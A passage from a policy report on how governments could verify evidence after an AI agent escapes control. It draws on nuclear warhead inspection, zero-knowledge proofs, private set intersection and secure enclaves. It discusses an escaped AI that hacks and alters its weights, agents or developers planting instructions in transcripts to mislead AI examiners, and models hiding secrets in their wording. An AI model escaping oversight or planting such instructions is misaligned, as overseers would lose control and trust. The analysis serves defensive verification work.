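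It is hard to satisfy both the host and the inspector. Philippe, Barak and Glaser report in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that people who work on these devices usually conclude that the host would have to supply them. The host can then be fairly sure that nothing leaks, but the inspector has to look for hidden switches in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools. After the measurement, the inspector can't take the device away for a proper examination because it has processed secret data.

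Philippe and colleagues suggest that an inspector could instead supply a device for the host to use once and keep. The host runs it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals and commits to the result without revealing it. The host then takes the device apart and releases the result only if the device worked as the inspector claimed. The main danger is that the inspector built it to measure something else. For example, a green light might secretly mean that the plutonium weighs more than an amount the inspector chose, and the host would have to discover this during its tests.

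### The UK-Norway trial

Britain and Norway tested an information barrier in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes how they swapped roles to reduce the risk of revealing real secrets. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played "Torland", a nuclear state that was dismantling an "Odin" bomb. British staff played inspectors from "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

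The two countries had designed the barrier together, and each had built a prototype. A detector measured gamma rays from the sealed container, and an electronic unit checked whether their energies matched the declared material. The unit showed a green light if enough of the material was present and a red light if not, then deleted the data. The inspectors used the barrier four times during the dismantling, and it confirmed the material each time.

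Between measurements, they relied on seals to make sure nobody swapped the containers. They mixed glitter into glue, applied it to each seal and photographed the random pattern, which would be very hard to copy. This worked well, although some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors also outnumbered their hosts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the same object had gone through the whole process. But they couldn't confirm that it had been an Odin bomb in the first place, because a green light showed only that the container held the declared material. The UK-Norway Initiative calls this the "initialisation problem". The trial also didn't test the double trust problem, since the two friendly governments only pretended to check the host's equipment for tampering.

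Progress since then has been slow. By 2012 the partners were testing the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The barrier checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. The partners also wrote the software in two kinds of programming language to learn which version was easier to check for tampering. Eight years after the work began, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described the barrier as a "research tool".

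In another exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010, the two sides hadn't agreed on enough in advance. The hosts would not explain how the bomb's container was built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could defeat the seals or fool the detector. The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be much use, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. An American developer that had to let in Chinese experts two days after an AI escaped would probably be just as cautious.

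### A test that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed doing without the information barrier. Their method is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

To see how this works, suppose Alice has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. Out of his sight, she puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. They had agreed on 100 beforehand, so he learns nothing about how many marbles were in the cups.

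If the second cup held only 30 marbles, Alice could try to hide this by putting 63 in one bucket and 70 in the other. That would work only if Bob happened to pair the cups and buckets the way she wanted. Otherwise he would count 107 and 93.

The warhead test uses bubbles instead of marbles. Each detector is a glass tube of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble that stays visible, so anyone can count the bubbles afterwards. The tube has no electronics that could hide a switch or a transmitter.

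Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The two sides choose a warhead at random from a site where the host keeps weapons ready for use. This is the template. They seal it and the item to be tested in containers, and keep both under guard on the way to the inspection site.
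2. They agree on the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source. Suppose this is 5,000.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to be measured.
4. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position, and secretly preloads a pair of detectors with the rest. If the warhead would produce 2,000, the host preloads 3,000. The preloads together form a negative of the warhead's image, which the inspector must not see.
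5. The inspector chooses which detector in each pair goes with the template and which goes with the tested item.
6. The host exposes both objects to the neutron beam, and the detectors behind them gain more bubbles.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. If the objects match and the host was honest, every detector shows about 5,000, as if there had been no warhead in the beam.

The counts won't be exactly 5,000 because neutrons hit droplets at random. They typically vary by the square root of the expected count, or about 71. A reading of 5,060 would be unremarkable, but 5,300 would be suspicious.

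This random variation could itself reveal the secret if the host somehow put exactly 3,000 bubbles in every detector. Only the 2,000 from the warhead would then vary, typically by about 45, and an inspector with enough readings could work back from 45 to 2,000. The host avoids this by making the preloads with neutrons too, so that they vary in the same random way. The total then typically varies by about 71, however many of the bubbles came from the warhead.

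### How the inspector's choice catches a cheat

A host with a fake warhead could prepare one set of detectors to match the template and another to match the fake. The inspector would have an even chance of pairing each set with the wrong object, which would produce an obvious mismatch. If the host prepares new detectors and the inspector makes a new choice each round, the probability that the cheating goes undetected for *n* rounds is (1/2)^*n*. Over five rounds, the inspector has about a 97% chance of catching it.

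Testing many items together takes less work. Philippe and colleagues give the example of 25 items that the host claims are identical to a template. If one is fake, the host can hide it only if its one special set of detectors ends up with that item, rather than with one of the other 24 items or the template. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so a single round catches the fake about 96% of the time.

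These figures assume that a mismatch always shows up in the counts. Glaser and colleagues tested this in a computer simulation of a non-nuclear test object, replacing its tungsten rings with lead. They set the test strictly enough that 5% of genuine items would fail and need retesting. With that setting, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99% of the fakes.

A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets. If a preload doesn't match the object, the counts are no longer uniform, and the leftover pattern can reveal part of the design.

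### Steel and aluminium cubes at Princeton

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues reported the first physical test in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern that stood in for a warhead, then fired neutrons through it at a row of seven bubble detectors. An agreed maximum of only 154 bubbles was enough to expose three altered patterns. A fourth, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, became clear only after they averaged five runs.

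The team published a larger version in 2016. They ran each case ten times and added up the bubbles, for an effective maximum of about 1,200. They then calculated how often a genuine item would produce counts at least as uneven as the ones they saw:

| Object in the beam | How often a genuine item would look this uneven |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% of the time |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Almost never |
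| One steel cube added | Almost never |
| One steel cube removed | Almost never |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% of the time |

The matching object's result looked like random noise, as it should. The subtlest fake would fail a test that rejects 5% of genuine items but pass one that rejects only 1%. The researchers recommended repeating the test or setting a stricter standard to catch differences this small.

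The experiment showed that the preloading works, but it was far simpler than a real inspection. The team used one neutron energy, viewed each object from one angle and tested no nuclear material. Bubbles also overlapped in the photographs used for counting, so the researchers had to correct the totals. Telling weapons-grade plutonium from a less suitable grade would probably require neutrons of a different energy.

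### What critics at Sandia found

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, reviewed the method in September 2014. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues praised the inspector's last-minute choice as a way to gain confidence without seeing secret data. But they doubted that a procedure borrowed from cryptography would work as well on physical objects.

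Computers can repeat a cryptographic test many times in seconds, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours. Mistakes by an honest host are also more dangerous. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the counts. If the neutron source never switches on, the detectors still contain only the preload, and the inspector sees the entire negative. Even tiny errors could gradually reveal the design if they were the same every time and the inspector kept the results.

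The panel suggested tipping all the detectors into a box before counting, so that the inspector would see whether any count was wrong but not where it came from. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposed another safeguard, in which the detectors are photographed on film that is left undeveloped while the host checks the counts in private. If nothing has leaked, the host releases the detectors, and the inspector compares them with the developed film to make sure the host hasn't changed anything.

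Marleau and colleagues also noted that a zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who takes part, since the two sides could have faked the record together. If Washington convinced Beijing in a private test that an AI was out of control, other governments would still have to trust both of them.

Marleau developed CONFIDANTE, a zero-knowledge method of imaging warheads, according to Research & Development World. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* describes a method that protects the measurements with a physical hash, without electronics or software.

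### Finding a genuine template

Comparing two objects shows only that they match. The Sandia panel pointed out that the items a host presents could all be identical and still be equivalent to "an empty container". In Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, the panel wrote that the method pushes the problem of authenticating a warhead "elsewhere".

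Choosing the template from a missile that is ready for use is a reasonable answer, because a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences. But this doesn't prove that the template is genuine, especially if the host knows which missiles the inspector might choose and has time to prepare. The panel noted that the template must also be available at every later inspection, and that the inspector must still be sure nobody has replaced it.

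### What carries over to AI

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the best-known account of the method, suggests that a similar technique could compare confidential data without first measuring them. A dispute over a runaway AI could involve such a comparison. Suppose that, in the invented case, German police seize a server holding a copy of the AI. China wants to know whether the copy is the American company's model. Germany doesn't want to give anyone a dangerous model, and the United States doesn't want to show China the original.

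A hash would identify only an exact copy. If the agent has altered its weights, the hash would no longer match, but most of the numbers may still be nearly the same. A computer could load both files, measure how similar they are and show a green light if the similarity is above an agreed threshold. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have very different weights. A close match would be strong evidence that one came from the other, or that both came from the same earlier model.

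The computer might also run an attribute check, which would show only whether the copy can complete a particular hacking task, not how it does so. As with warheads, a cheat who knew the threshold could prepare a model that just passed.

The template problem applies here too. If an American spy agency had sent out a specially trained agent, the agency could have the company present that agent's weights as those of an ordinary research model, and the two files would match perfectly. For a model already on sale, Beijing could reduce this risk by checking which model was serving customers at a moment it chose at random. That wouldn't work for an unreleased prototype, like the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. An earlier commitment to the prototype's weights would at least show that the company hadn't created the file after the incident.

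It is much harder to show that a captured model is *not* a developer's. If a Chinese company accused of an attack offered ten models for comparison and none matched, the American side would still wonder whether it had withheld an eleventh. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty with warheads that a state never declares.

The physical limits that make warhead inspections workable mostly don't apply to AI. An AI's weights are easy to copy and swap. Swapping a warhead takes people, vehicles and time, and might break a seal, whereas someone who controls a computer could swap a file in seconds. A dishonest program could also load one file for the test and run another afterwards, while a warhead can't detect a neutron beam and change in response.

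Bubble detectors avoid the double trust problem because they contain no electronics, but comparing two weights files requires a computer. The developer would worry that the computer might leak the weights, and Beijing would worry that someone had programmed it to give a false pass. Digital zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this need for trust, because the verifier can check the proof on its own machine.

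Even a computer that works exactly as intended could reveal too much if Beijing could use it repeatedly. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. Those answers are far too few to reconstruct a model's weights, but if Beijing could submit its own files, it might learn whether the American model was based on a particular earlier one. The two sides would need to agree beforehand which files to compare and how many times.

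## Cryptographic proofs and sealed computers for AI evidence

With a digital zero-knowledge proof, Washington could run a calculation on its secret data and send Beijing a file showing that the result is correct. Beijing would check the file with its own software.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure between a prover, which makes a claim, and a verifier, which checks it. The procedure must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

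Cryptographers test for zero knowledge by asking whether someone without the secret could write a fake record of the exchange that looks just like a real one. If so, the real record can't be giving the secret away. (The faker gets to choose the verifier's questions in advance, which a real prover can't do.)

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial AI services, sets targets for all three. An honest company should fail to produce a proof for at most about one answer in a million. A dishonest one should have at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting a seriously false answer accepted, even after an enormous number of attempts. The proof should hide the model's weights, its developer's hidden instructions and its chain of thought. In a dispute between states, completeness matters as much as soundness, because Beijing might treat a failed proof as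 an admission of guilt.

### How to check a long calculation quickly

A language model produces text by adding up a huge number of products, which is why many proof systems depend on a fast way to check a sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common method, called sumcheck. Suppose a developer has committed to four numbers, 1, 1, 3 and 6, and claims that they add up to 11. The verifier could easily add four numbers without sumcheck, but the same method works for billions.

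The developer first writes the numbers as a formula, 1 + 2x + 3xy, which gives all four when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then goes as follows:

1. For each value of x, the developer adds the two numbers and sends the totals as a formula, 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where this formula gives 37.
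3. The developer sends a formula for that x alone, 11 + 15y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where the new formula gives 71. The developer then uses the commitment to show that the original formula also gives 71 when x is 5 and y is 4.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random x. The developer would then have to keep lying until the last step, where the commitment would expose the lie. Each doubling of the list adds only one round, so a list of a billion numbers needs about 30 rounds.

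The formulas still reveal something about the numbers, so a zero-knowledge system mixes in random values to hide that information. The developer's software can also replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the software has produced so far, because the developer can't control the hash's value. The proof then becomes a single file that anyone can check, so Washington could send the same file to Beijing, Berlin and Brasília.

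### What a proof could show about an incident

Washington could prove that a model with certain committed weights produces a given output from a given input. For example, if Chinese technicians found an attack script on a server in Shanghai, the American developer could prove that its model writes exactly that script when given the agent's instructions and history, without revealing anything about the weights.

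However, almost any model will write a particular script if the input asks it to copy that script. The proof would therefore show very little if the developer could choose the input freely and keep all of it secret. To prevent this, the input should match a commitment the developer lodged before the dispute.

A proof also doesn't show when the calculation took place. Song's system proves that the company has a consistent record of the calculation, but not which machine ran it. A developer could rerun its model after an attack, produce an innocent-looking transcript and truthfully prove that the model had written it. The system also doesn't verify that what outside tools return is true, and their output can make up much of an agent's transcript. If the developer invented a reply from a hacked server, the model would treat it as real and the proof would still be valid.

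Washington could instead prove that a committed log contains a command to revoke the agent's passwords before noon on a certain day, without revealing the command itself. It could also check every entry to prove that none came from an employee's account.

Proofs about logs take much less computation because they don't involve running a model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the core of the proof takes 2.8 microseconds for each step of a common hash function. If each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline took up a kilobyte, hashing them all would take about 280,000 steps, or less than a second for that part of the proof. But the proof can only use what is in the log. If the software labels another agent's message "user", as OpenClaw's did, it will count as a person's message in the proof.

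### What it costs to prove a model's output

The resources needed to prove a language model's output have fallen quickly. The table gives text length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and model size in parameters, which are the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| System | Model size | Text covered | Proving time on one AI chip | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
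| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from Xia and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a check that needs much less computation, in which the developer commits to the whole calculation and opens a random path through it. The commitment takes milliseconds, but each check gives the verifier some of the model's weights.

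Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry partners. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The developer must also commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving an answer takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. FlashProve is faster than its model's size suggests because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token.

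The two newest systems have different weaknesses. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices a model makes between likely words, but its proofs leak a little information about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and by default each of its proofs covers only one token. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but checks them less strictly.

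### Thousands of long transcripts

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts. If each contained 100,000 tokens, FlashProve would need about two weeks to process them on one chip, or a little over three hours on a hundred. The proofs would take up about 2.4 terabytes, and a government could afford the computing and storage.

Transcript length is a bigger obstacle than cost. An agent's next action depends on everything in its transcript, but FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg tested Sable on no more than 16,384. A third system, from the company Attestable, is limited to about 16,000, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Cutting a long transcript into short pieces wouldn't help, because a model given only the latest piece does a different calculation from one given the whole transcript.

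The model in the proof may also differ from the one that ran. AI companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can vary with the software and the number of requests the machine handles at once. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version disagreed with the original about the likeliest next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the disagreements were independent, the chance of reproducing a 100-token passage exactly would be less than 1 in 1,000, even at the 6.8% rate. A developer could therefore prove an old transcript word for word only if the agent was already using the whole-number version when it produced the transcript.

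Song's system works with the ordinary model and checks random samples of the calculation, allowing for rounding. But at the default setting, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Someone hiding an order from an officer would need to change far fewer. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work, and the system already needed 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

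Proofs about logs would therefore be more practical than proofs about what the model wrote for an incident in the near future. But at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the researcher Bing-Jyue Chen described how his group and others had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over two years. This progress makes real-time proofs for the most advanced models more plausible in the coming years. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify rules on the pace of AI development. If governments adopted those rules, developers might already be using provable versions of their models when an incident began.

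### Finding common entries in two secret lists

A victim and a developer may only need to know whether they have seen the same attacker. Private set intersection lets them find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) defines a version in which one side learns the shared entries and the other learns only the length of the first side's list.

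Exchanging hashes of network addresses would be simpler, but the addresses are too easy to guess. A rival could hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses within minutes and look for matches.

In a worked example, a Chinese company has 40 indicators from a break-in, and an American developer has 60,000 addresses, account names and file hashes from its agents' logs. They could compare them like this:

1. The company turns each of its entries into a number, scrambles the numbers with a secret key and sends them to the developer.
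2. The developer scrambles the company's 40 numbers again with its own key and returns them in the same order. It also scrambles its own 60,000 entries once and sends those in random order.
3. The company scrambles the 60,000 with its key and looks for any that match its 40.

The method works because the order of scrambling doesn't matter. Each side scrambles a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Suppose the prime is 23, an entry becomes the number 5, and the secret powers are 3 for the company and 7 for the developer. If the company goes first, it turns 5 into 10, and the developer turns 10 into 14. If the developer goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and the company turns 17 into 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the entry.

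Suppose the company finds three matches: the address of a rented server, an outside storage account and the hash of a script. It learns that these three entries are in the developer's list, and nothing about the other 59,997. The developer learns only that the company had 40 indicators, unless the company reports the result or they repeat the procedure with their roles swapped.

A match is stronger evidence when the entry is rare. A long random account name would almost never appear in the logs of an uninvolved company, but the address of a popular code-sharing site would appear in nearly everyone's. The two sides should therefore remove common entries before comparing. A more private version reveals only the number of matches, but then three popular websites would look the same as three of the attacker's secret accounts.

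Several victims could also take part. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes how to find addresses that appear on at least an agreed number of participants' lists, while each participant learns only about its own entries. This could help the German company in the invented case, because network addresses count as personal data under EU law.

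### Cheating with guesses

The procedure hides each list but doesn't check that its entries are real. A Chinese intelligence officer could add all 65,536 addresses in a block belonging to an American cloud company and learn which of them the developer's agents had contacted. The developer would notice that the list had grown from 40 entries to more than 65,000, so a limit on length would stop this, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding a few good guesses.

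Guesses could also produce false evidence. If the company already knew the address of one of the developer's test servers, it could add that address to its list and present the match as proof of an attack. To guard against this, the company could commit to its list before contacting the developer, and both sides could compare only entries that nobody could guess, such as passwords and long random account names. The credentials that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in would have been suitable for this comparison.

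A guilty developer would more likely omit the agent's accounts from its list to avoid a match, so finding no matches would be weak evidence of innocence. A developer could strengthen that evidence with a zero-knowledge proof that its list includes every address in a log it had committed to earlier.

### Examining transcripts inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's operator, could handle questions too complicated for these methods. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can use this signed statement, called a remote attestation, to confirm from a distance which program is running.

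Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how two parties can use this technology to run tests on each other's secret data. A joint examination of the transcripts might go as follows:

1. The two governments agree on a program, and experts from both sides read its code.
2. The program starts in the enclave, and both sides check the attestation to make sure it is the version they approved.
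3. The developer sends its transcripts and Beijing sends the traces it found on Chinese servers, all in encrypted form. Only the approved program can decrypt them.
4. The program compares the transcripts with hashes that the developer lodged before the incident, then runs the agreed tests.
5. It releases only the agreed answers, which the chip signs, and deletes everything else.

The answers might show whether any employee's account sent an agent instructions between two dates, and whether the script from Shanghai appears in a transcript. Beijing could keep some of its tests secret so the developer couldn't prepare for them. Baker and colleagues note that the program could still protect the developer by limiting each test to a very small output, such as "pass" or "fail".

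An enclave can read a transcript of any length at close to normal speed. The UK's AI Security Institute used enclaves to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But the participants wanted to work together, so the pilot couldn't show whether a rival would accept the results.

### Whose chips a rival would trust

An enclave requires both sides to trust the chip. As Song points out, an attestation depends on the manufacturer's secret keys, its software and how well the chip resists leaks. Beijing might fear that an American manufacturer would help US intelligence sign a false attestation. Huawei has worked on this technology too, but Washington would have the same fear about its chips.

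In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that could defeat such protections on widely used chips. The government that hosts the computer would have long, unsupervised access to it and far more money than most researchers. Baker and colleagues had already described the record of security features in chips as "mixed at best". They cite 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies, and the case of a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component.

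Requiring one American and one Chinese chip to produce the same answer would prevent either government from faking it alone. But both chips would hold the transcripts, which would leak if either chip was insecure.

Baker and colleagues describe a more promising arrangement, in which each side controls what it cares about most. Beijing would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so that it could trust their answers. Americans would control the area around it, block radio signals, watch the operators, search everyone who left and let out only the agreed information. Both sides would still have to worry about bribery and hidden transmitters. Washington would probably also want to destroy the computers afterwards.

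A treaty on AI development might need such rooms to check the work of thousands of chips over several months, but examining one incident would need only a few machines. If the program only had to search text, it could run on simple, older processors that both sides could inspect more thoroughly than a modern AI chip.

### How soon these methods could be ready

Neither of the two main reports on verifying AI agreements describes the technical methods as ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that until research makes substantial progress, states could probably circumvent both the security features built into AI chips and separate monitoring devices. They found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not been built or tested.

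Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expected basic versions of confidential testing to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They estimated that researchers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring device in less than two years. Most of the other methods they reviewed would take years of research, and they called mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order".

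Both reports came out before FlashProve and Sable, so their assessments of cryptographic proofs may be too cautious. But neither of those systems makes chips harder to break into. The reports also concern agreements that cover a country's large-scale AI work, which is a much bigger task than examining one incident. Preparing a single secure room might take months rather than years, but that would still be far too slow if work began after an AI had escaped.

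Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. After an escape, Chinese experts could similarly watch American staff search the logs, if the United States let them in.

### Letting an AI examine the evidence

A simple program can search for an employee's account name, but it can't judge whether an ambiguous message was an order. A human expert could, but would remember any secrets they saw. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could examine secret material and reveal only its findings. Baker and colleagues also consider letting AI agents run tests inside secure facilities, because human testers make it harder to protect confidentiality.

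Such an AI could read all 1,300 transcripts, look for signs that someone had staged the escape, and follow up on anything odd. It would then fill in a short form, and the operators would delete its memory. Wijk and colleagues have already used AI agents to read most of OpenAI's transcripts, though without the secrecy.

The idea would work only if both governments trusted the AI. Beijing wouldn't trust an American model to judge an American company, and Washington would fear that a Chinese model had secret instructions to leak what it read. Both sides could inspect the same open-weight model, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the idea depends on favourable developments in AI.

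The transcripts could also mislead the examiner, because either the developer or the runaway agent could have planted instructions for any AI reading them to report an accident. Even an honest examiner could make mistakes, as the agents that Wijk and colleagues used sometimes did.

Two precautions would reduce these risks. First, each government could supply its own model to examine the same evidence in the sealed room. If the models disagreed, the governments would at least know which question to pursue by other means. Second, the governments could test the models beforehand on a mix of genuine and staged transcripts, much as chemical-weapons laboratories receive control samples. The form should contain only tick-boxes, because a model that can write freely could hide secrets in its choice of words.

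### Facts that are not in the data

Each of these tools proves a statement about data, so none could rule out a spoken order. Interviews with staff would be more useful for this. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and closer to ready than the technical methods, because a violation involving many people is hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, listed 287 contributors. But a secret order to an agent might involve only two or three people, and a government could choose people it trusted to lie.

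These tools also cannot prove that the data are complete, since the developer may have run other agents without recording them. Baker and colleagues describe a partial check called compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much work a data centre's chips did, for example from their power use, and compare this with the declared work. If the declared transcripts accounted for 97% of the work that 1,000 chips did during the incident, the missing 3% would equal 30 chips running full-time. Anthropic's comparison for FlashProve ran a model with 400 billion parameters on eight chips, so 30 could easily run a small secret operation.

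Proving that the operators cannot stop the system is just as hard. An agreed program could confirm from the logs which measures they had tried, but not what would happen if they tried another.

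## How a warning between governments could proceed in stages

Some of these methods would take weeks to carry out or months to prepare, but an escaped AI could spread within hours. A government could therefore warn its rival in stages, starting with steps that are quick and reveal little. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel that could carry the first message, but they have published very little about how it would work.

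### The planned US-China channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert channel to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. The two governments would use it to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented it as a way to communicate, not a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that subject. China's official account of the meeting did not mention the proposal.

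Five days later, President Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington. Kelly and colleagues wrote that day that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up the channel. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement but used the term "AI". Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

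Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American announcement did not define an incident, and the Chinese one did not either. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent said each side could use the channel to warn the other promptly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That would cover the invented case, in which Washington reports an American AI. It might not cover a victim that doesn't know whose AI attacked it, as Hugging Face didn't for a week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent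 also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published descriptions also included no response time or rules about evidence.

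The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't seem to have filled these gaps. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the two militaries kept to this, an officer would be responsible for each of these decisions, and an examiner could ask for that officer's records. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

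### What older channels can and can't do

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments therefore set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963. They chose a teleprinter because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a conversation through interpreters. Operators tested the link every hour.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. He offered no proof, but Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went. Johnson's message is a good model for the first message about a runaway AI because its claim was small and Moscow could check it for itself.

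The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle more routine messages. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices of missile launches and other treaty matters in fixed formats. They sent about 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone, so they knew the link worked and what each message meant.

In 2013 the two countries agreed to use these centres for cyber incidents too. On 31 October 2016, the United States used the link to warn Russia about interference in the US election. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply until after the election, when it denied the accusation, according to *The Washington Post*. The link delivered the warning as designed, but this made no visible difference to what Russia said.

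Sometimes the other government does not answer. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The two countries had set up a hotline between their leaders a year earlier. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

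An AI channel could partly avoid this problem by having duty officers confirm receipt without their leaders' approval. Confirming receipt would commit Beijing to nothing, and technicians could start checking the message while leaders decided whether to talk.

### The facts a nuclear accident report must contain

The closest existing rules on what a warning should contain come from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union admitted the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months later. It requires a state to report any accident whose radiation could significantly affect another country, and to supply eight kinds of information as they become available. Each has a rough equivalent for AI:

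| What the convention requires | Possible equivalent for a runaway AI |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the operators lost control, and which countries have copies |
| The facility or activity involved | The developer, and whether it was training, testing or selling the model |
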